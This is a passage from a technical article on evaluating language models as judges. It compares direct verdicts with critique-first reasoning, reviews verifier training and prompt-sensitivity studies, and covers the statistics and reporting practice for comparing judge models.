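A judge that solves the problem itself may also never reach a verdict. In another example from Khalifa and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B judges a 16-step solution about a continued fraction. It finds and explains the error in step 6, but then computes the fraction numerically, gets a value that conflicts with its own algebra, and gets stuck in a loop attempting to reconcile the two. On a different item, QwQ-32B-Preview gets stuck repeating the same sentence about a function.

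The 14-billion-parameter model's inaccurate critiques spike at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, just below the 8,192-token limit the team set for its trained verifier, so most of the critiques in that spike may be unfinished. The spike doesn't show that length causes errors, because hard items take longer and are easier to get wrong. Most of the accurate critiques were under 3,000 tokens, but lowering the limit to that length would make longer critiques invalid without improving them.

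### What training changes

A small amount of training can reduce some of these failures. To get the 1,000 training critiques mentioned earlier, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K. They kept only critiques of at most 4,096 tokens that had a readable label for every step, with all labels matching the dataset's human labels. They then trained four reasoning models on these critiques, which averaged 1,037 tokens.

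| Model | F1 on OlympiadBench | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 51.4% → 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 18.2% → 1.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 13.3% → 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 7.9% → 15.1% |

As explained earlier, the metric here is probably not ProcessBench F1. Much of the smallest model's gain must come from finishing its critiques at all. QwQ-32B-Preview scored higher even though it produced more invalid outputs, so its judging must have improved. Part of R1-Qwen-14B's 14.5-point gain was available without training, because the team's best prompt had already raised its score to 77.7.

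Training the 14-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on one graphics processor. In a larger experiment, the team tried a looser filter that checked only whether the last label agreed with the final answer. This kept almost twice as many critiques but produced a substantially worse verifier, probably because it let in critiques that reached the right verdict for bad reasons.

DeepCritic aims to make critiques less shallow. In its first stage, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiques a solution one step at a time. It then writes a second critique of each step, which either checks the step in a different way or looks for flaws in the first critique, and merges the two. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,500 solutions with such critiques. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

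| Critic | Average F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training | 34.1 |
| After the first stage | 54.1 |
| After the second stage, with automatic labels | 63.5 |
| After the second stage, with human labels | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without critic training | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 |

In the last two rows, an ordinary reasoning model of the same size came within four points of the finished critic. With a majority vote over eight replies, the gap was 0.6 points (70.5 against 69.9). Much of the gain from DeepCritic's training may come from learning to reason at length, which reasoning models already do. The critiques did become more useful, though. With feedback from the trained critic, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 74.0% to 77.2%.

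Both projects trained on mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues found that their verifier also helped select answers in physics and programming, but when they trained it on 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000, it got better at mathematics and somewhat worse in other subjects.

### When a direct verdict is good enough

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes a two-stage method in which a judge checks a note against a list of facts. With reasoning turned off, this method did better than judging the note with one prompt. But reasoning did change the judge's answers in a small pilot of a three-stage version, where the judge could also label a fact "partial" if the note partly covered it. Without reasoning, the judge answered 36 questions in about 190 tokens and never used that label. At medium effort, it wrote over 1,000 reasoning tokens and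 did use it. The pilot had only a handful of notes, but it suggests that a judge that never uses the middle of its scale when answering directly is a warning sign, and one that is easy to check for.

The table gives a starting point for common tasks.

| Task | First choice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers where the better one is obvious | Direct | The two modes usually agreed in the examples of Zhang and colleagues |
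| Safety judgments under a detailed policy | Direct, with a rubric | Jayarao and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no checks against a list of facts | Direct | *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* |
| Numerical scores, if token probabilities are available | Direct, using the mean | *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* |
| Labels with a middle category | Reasoning | *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* |
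| Choosing the better of two answers with a small model | Reasoning | *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* |
| Mathematics, code and proofs | Reasoning | Jayarao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues |
| Solutions with a right answer and possibly wrong steps | Reasoning, plus human checks | Sun and colleagues |

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, so a trial with the actual judge is more informative than the table. The evaluator can run the judge with and without reasoning on the same labeled items and count the verdicts that change. Small trials are easy to overinterpret. If reasoning corrects 24 of 300 verdicts and makes 15 correct ones wrong, the gain is 3 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is compatible with no gain. The same proportions on 1,500 items would give a standard error of 0.9.

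Whether a 3-point gain in accuracy is worth paying for depends mostly on the number of verdicts. Suppose a direct verdict costs $0.002 and a reasoned one costs $0.010. Each additional correct verdict then costs about $0.27. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, reasoning adds $8, which seems too little to justify using a less accurate judge. For a training run that needs ten million verdicts, it adds $80,000, which could justify a router or direct verdicts on the easy items.

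## Separating the effect of a prompt from a difference in ability

Evaluators who compare several models as judges usually send all of them the same prompt. The ranking can be wrong if that prompt makes some of the models skip their critique.

In an invented example, two models judge the same items with one short prompt. Model A gives direct verdicts on half the items and gets 55% of them right. It critiques the other half and gets 85% right. Model B critiques every item and gets 75% right. The evaluator then switches to a prompt that makes both models critique every item, and A is now as accurate on the items it used to judge directly as on the others.

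| | Short prompt | Prompt that requires a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, items it skipped at first | 55% | 85% |
| Model A, other items | 85% | 85% |
| Model A, all items | 70% | 85% |
| Model B, all items | 75% | 75% |

B leads by five points with the first prompt, and A leads by ten with the second. A much smaller improvement would still reverse the ranking. By the score formula given earlier, A overtakes B once A's accuracy on the skipped items passes 65%. But a model doesn't skip items at random, so only a rerun would show whether A overtakes B.

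The first score correctly describes how A performs with the short prompt, so someone who can't change that prompt should choose B. But the score is misleading if the evaluator treats it as a measure of how well A can judge.

### Early studies of format and wording

Research on this problem began with ordinary tasks rather than judging. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitalization of a label or the punctuation after it. They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, mostly with Llama 2 and Falcon models. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76.

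Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that worked well for one model was only slightly more likely to work well for another, so a single arbitrary format can favor one model by chance.

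In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the wording instead. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, mostly with around 200 paraphrases of each instruction, and collected about 6.5 million responses. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's average accuracy by 28 points and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

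That last example is extreme because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the pair of paraphrases whose rankings disagreed most. They tested each of the 200 paraphrases on only 100 items, so some of the almost 20,000 possible pairs would disagree badly by chance. The general result is more convincing. The choice of paraphrase made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks with automatically generated paraphrases.

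### Reasoning models in 2025

Small reasoning models' scores can change a lot even when the prompt stays the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on competition mathematics 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition varied by up to 15 percentage points. The test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

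They also compared three prompt settings: a mathematics prompt inside the model's chat template, the chat template alone, and the bare question. Models trained to follow instructions did best with the mathematics prompt and worst without a template. A chat template can contain the tag that opens the thinking block, so leaving out the template may affect both how a model reads the question and whether it thinks.

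Many published improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models under the same conditions. For example, the Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In the rerun on AIME 2024, the original model averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%. The standard deviations were 4.6 to 7.7 points, so the differences were well within the noise.

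Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, averaged 64 runs for each setting, which makes small effects easier to see. They tested four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters:

| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (an identical rerun) | At most 1.4 points |
| Instruction before or after the question | Less than 2 points |
| Version of the AIME dataset | Up to 3.9 points |
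| Order of the options, or position of the right answer, on GPQA Diamond | Mostly more than 5 points |

The position of the instruction made little difference here. But in both positions, the instruction asked the models to reason ("Let's think step by step") and then put the final answer in a box, so the result doesn't show what would happen with an instruction to output only the answer.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

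Some of this sensitivity may come from strict answer extraction, which lowered Llama-3-8B's score by many points in the Last Letter test described earlier. If the program accepts "B" but not "The best option is B", and different prompts lead to different phrasings, the model's accuracy will seem to depend on the prompt.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the sensitivity in earlier research. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the replies both by conventional methods and with a language model that compared each reply with the reference answer. The table shows how closely the models' rankings agreed across templates, where 1 means identical rankings.

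| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Scoring by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. On MATH, the conventional scoring program could recognize equivalent expressions, so it did about as well as the language model. People who checked a sample of the replies mostly agreed with the language model's scores.

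This is strong evidence that poor scoring can be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. The same objection applies to the earlier studies. Sclar and colleagues mainly took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on 29 of their 39 tasks.

In the multiple-choice comparison, the conventional method also used the probabilities of the options, so the model never wrote a reply. The other method let the model answer freely, so it could write some reasoning first. Part of the improvement on the first three benchmarks may therefore come from letting the model write rather than from better scoring.

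Some sensitivity to the prompt also remained after the scoring improved. When people graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, only 52% of the questions had the same result with all 12 templates. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) has an even clearer example of a scoring artifact, because it scores the same replies in two ways. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, five small models averaged 14.2% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 79.6% for the other prompts and the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. Rescoring the same replies with a program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5%. An evaluator who used only the first program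 could easily have concluded that reasoning makes these models less accurate.

However, better scoring can't fix a wrong direct verdict. If a judge replies "−1" to a flawed solution without examining it, the program reads the reply correctly and is right to mark the verdict wrong. This is why A loses its lead in the invented example.

Hua and colleagues didn't test this case, since none of their template sets contrasts an instruction to give only the answer with an instruction to reason first. The templates for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, all ask for a short answer, and those for the multiple-choice benchmarks mostly differ in how they label the options and ask for the choice. All seven models also lack a thinking mode, so the researchers couldn't have detected a prompt that suppresses a thinking block.

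An evaluator can tell the two causes apart by keeping the raw replies and rescoring them with a more tolerant program. If this closes the gap between two prompts, the scoring was at fault. If the gap remains and the worse prompt has a higher direct-verdict rate, missing reasoning is a likely cause, and the rerun described earlier can test it.

### Results from 2026

Results from the 2026 studies vary with the model and with what the researchers changed. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text to be classified. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points for all five of their main models, both on sorting news by topic and on labeling the sentiment of film reviews. The same change made little difference on two benchmarks that need more reasoning. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how much smaller the drop would be with a more tolerant scoring program.

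They also tested a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. On all five benchmarks, its accuracy varied more across prompts than that of any of the other nine models. On the film reviews, it varied by 92 points. The researchers don't explain this, but they allowed only 32 tokens for most answers, and a reasoning model would often reach that limit before finishing its thinking block. If that is the cause, the best prompts for this model were those that made it skip its reasoning.

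In the largest recent study of judges, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each judging prompt and tested all five wordings on five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the judges received an identical prompt five times, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten people who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

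The researchers also had a judge rank four other models by the quality of their answers. With different wordings of the judging prompt, the models changed position in 43.3% of comparisons on SQuAD v2, a set of factual questions. In one set of everyday conversations, they never did. The consistency of individual verdicts doesn't fully explain this difference, because the judges were more consistent on factual correctness than on most other qualities. Perhaps the four models were almost equally good at the factual questions, so a few different verdicts were enough to reorder them.

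Many of these prompts probably led to direct verdicts with every wording. In the paper's main example, one version ends "respond with ONLY 'Yes' or 'No'" and the other ends "Answer with 'Yes' or 'No'". So the study measures how much judges vary between similar prompts, not the effect of adding a critique. It also includes few reasoning models. A small extra test compares GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, but it measures how often the two models agree with each other, not how sensitive either one is to wording.

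Two other studies found that simple paraphrases made little difference. Madur gave five models ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios, and each model reached the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine pairs, with thinking on or off. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could be considerably lower. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of whether models understand implied meaning in English and Chinese, tried three wordings on eight models and found no overall effect on accuracy. But wording mattered for the prompts that asked for reasoning, so those may need more testing than a plain question does.

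No published study seems to have compared the leading models of late 2026 as judges both when told to output only a verdict and when told to critique first. Evaluators who need that comparison will have to run it themselves.

### One prompt for all models, or the best prompt for each

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest choosing the measure according to what the evaluator wants to know. They define two main ones, where score(M, p) is the accuracy of model M with prompt p, and k is the number of prompts:

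maximum performance = the highest of score(M, p₁), …, score(M, pₖ)

average performance = [score(M, p₁) + … + score(M, pₖ)] ÷ k

The maximum is useful to someone who can tune a prompt for one application, while the average shows how well a model performs with prompts not tuned for it. The two can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place with a maximum of 74%, but they averaged only 17% and 15%.

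| Choice of prompt | Question it answers | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The short prompt for both models | Which model should I use if I can't change this prompt? | B, 75% to 70% |
| The average of the two prompts | Which model does better with an untuned prompt? | A, 77.5% to 75% |
| The best prompt for each model | Which model judges better when someone has set it up well? | A, 85% to 75% |

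The main argument for a shared prompt is that it limits the evaluator's freedom to favor one model. If a developer spends a week tuning the prompt for a new model and an hour on the prompt for its rival, the new model will probably score higher. A shared prompt also suits a public benchmark, because evaluators can give later models the same test. The main argument against it is that a prompt that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so using the same text for every model doesn't treat them equally.

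Researchers also disagree about settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, whereas Zhu and colleagues recommend rerunning the models being compared under identical conditions instead of copying their published scores. An evaluator can largely follow both by using the same items, scoring program and amount of tuning for each model, while letting the resulting prompt and temperature differ.

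It is also debatable whether skipping a critique should count against a model. If a model controls how much it thinks, skipping the critique on a hard item is a poor choice, and a real weakness for anyone who will use the model with a short prompt. But if one added sentence reliably fixes the problem, it shouldn't determine which model is chosen for a job where the evaluator controls the prompt. Reporting scores with and without that sentence lets readers decide.

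*LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares vision-language models with children on cognitive tasks, uses a compromise. The researchers tried several prompts and favored the one with the highest minimum score across models. They then tested all the models with the same prompt. In the invented example, this rule selects the critique prompt, because the lowest score is 75% with that prompt and 70% with the short one. The rule doesn't always favor reasoning, though. In the same study, step-by-step instructions lowered the accuracy of models with fewer than two billion parameters by 8 to 24 points on three tasks and produced more unreadable answers.

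When an evaluator picks the highest-scoring of several prompts for each model, that score tends to be too high. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the evaluator tries each on a different random set of 100 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100), or 4.3 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, or roughly 82%. The inflation is usually smaller when all the prompts use the same items, but it still grows with the number of prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the chosen prompt on new items.

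### Choosing the prompts and running the test

The first step is to write down the question the comparison should answer and the measure for answering it before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, it is tempting to pick whichever measure favors the expected winner.

Four prompts are enough for a useful test: two wordings of a short prompt and two of a prompt that requires a critique first. All four should use the same criteria for the verdict. If scores are similar within each kind of prompt but differ between the two kinds, the requirement to critique probably matters more than the exact wording. With only one prompt of each kind, the evaluator couldn't tell these effects apart.

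The evaluator should first try the prompts on perhaps 200 labeled items that won't appear in the final test, and fix any low token limits, unreadable verdicts and instructions that a model ignores. If each model will get its own prompt, every model should get the same number of candidate prompts and trial items. After these trials, the prompts and settings should not change.

Next, every model judges all the test items with every selected prompt. The evaluator should repeat the run, and Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs:

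N ≥ (z × s ÷ ε)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the score between runs, ε is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. With a margin of one point, the smallest distilled DeepSeek-R1 model needed 93 runs on AIME 2024 but only 26 on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. A judging test with 1,000 items will usually need far fewer runs. If a few trial runs have a standard deviation of one point, the formula gives 2.7, so three runs are enough. Because s is an estimate, Zhu and colleagues recalculate it as more runs come in.

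More runs reduce the random variation in the model's output, but they don't correct for having too few items. Running the 30 AIME problems 93 times gives a precise score for those problems, but a different set of 30 could still give a quite different score.

Testing several prompts several times is expensive, but some methods reduce the cost. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated average performance for OpenAI models by picking a random paraphrase for each item, so that one run covered many wordings. In a comparison of two judges, both should get the same paraphrase for a given item. Sclar and colleagues searched for the best and worst formats with a method that runs more of its evaluations on the formats that look most extreme. It covered 320 formats on GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task on average.

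Taking a vote across several prompts can make verdicts more reliable, but the benefit is easy to overstate. Subasic and colleagues report that scores backed by a majority of five prompts correlated with human scores at 0.55 to 0.63 on three datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single prompt on each. But the majority rule gives no score when fewer than three prompts agree, so it probably leaves out many of the hardest items. Averaging the five scores, which covers every item, gave correlations of 0.54 or 0.55. Subasic and colleagues didn't test whether running one prompt five times, with some randomness, would have helped as much.

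### Comparing two models on the same items

Because both models judge the same items, the evaluator should compare them item by item. The items on which both are right, or both wrong, don't affect the difference between them. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, only A is right on 90 and only B is right on 60. A leads by 30 items, or 3 points. The standard error, calculated as in the earlier rerun example, is

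√(90 + 60 − 30² ÷ 1,000) = 12.2 items, or 1.2 points

The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points, so A's lead is probably real. An evaluator who had only the overall scores, 80% for A and 77% for B, and treated them as independent would get a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval that includes zero. Sclar and colleagues checked their reversals with McNemar's test, a paired test of this kind.

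If the evaluator runs each item several times, they should first average each model's results for that item. Treating three runs of 1,000 items as 3,000 independent items would make the interval too narrow. For ProcessBench F1, the evaluator can instead use a bootstrap, drawing random samples with replacement from the flawed and the correct solutions and recalculating both models' F1 scores each time. The spread of the differences between their scores gives the interval.

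To find out whether a prompt affects one model more than another, the evaluator should compare the changes in their scores:

(A with critique − A with short prompt) − (B with critique − B with short prompt)

In the invented example, this is (85 − 70) − (75 − 75), or 15 points. A result near zero would mean that the new prompt helped both models about equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Calculating this quantity for each item and averaging gives a standard error in the usual way. Testing each model's change separately isn't enough, because one change can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two are almost the same size.

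The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that a prompt has no effect, since the test may be too small to detect one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) has a design suited to showing that any effect is small. It gives eight models questions from the American law school admission test with no system prompt, with a structured reasoning prompt, and with an instruction to reply with "ONLY the letter of the correct answer". It then tests whether the differences are within two points either way. The usual version of this test requires the whole 90% confidence interval for a difference to lie inside that margin.

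That standard is demanding. If two prompts give different results on 150 of 1,000 items, with equal numbers changing in each direction, the 90% interval for the difference still extends slightly more than two percentage points either side of zero. The evaluator would need more items to claim that the prompts are equivalent.

### What to report

A published comparison should include enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

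- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt and any examples, and which prompts the evaluator tried and rejected
- the exact model version, host, thinking setting, effort level, temperature and token limit
- the number of items and runs, and how the evaluator chose the items
- the rule that extracts the verdict, and whether an invalid output counts as wrong
- the raw replies, if the license and the privacy of the data allow it

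A report should give the results for each prompt separately. In the invented example below, for models A and B, each pair of figures gives the results for the two wordings of one kind of prompt. Invalid outputs count as wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short prompts | 70%, 71% | 75%, 74% |
| Direct-verdict rate, short prompts | 50%, 46% | 0%, 0% |
| Accuracy, critique-first prompts | 85%, 84% | 75%, 76% |
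| Direct-verdict rate, critique-first prompts | 0%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| Highest invalid-output rate | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Spread across all four prompts | 15 points | 2 points |

A's scores differ by only one point between the two wordings of each kind of prompt, so its large spread comes almost entirely from the change between kinds. Its direct-verdict rate falls with that change, and few outputs are invalid, so missing critiques are the most likely explanation for the spread. A report that gave results for only the first short prompt would show B five points ahead, and readers would have no reason to doubt that ranking.
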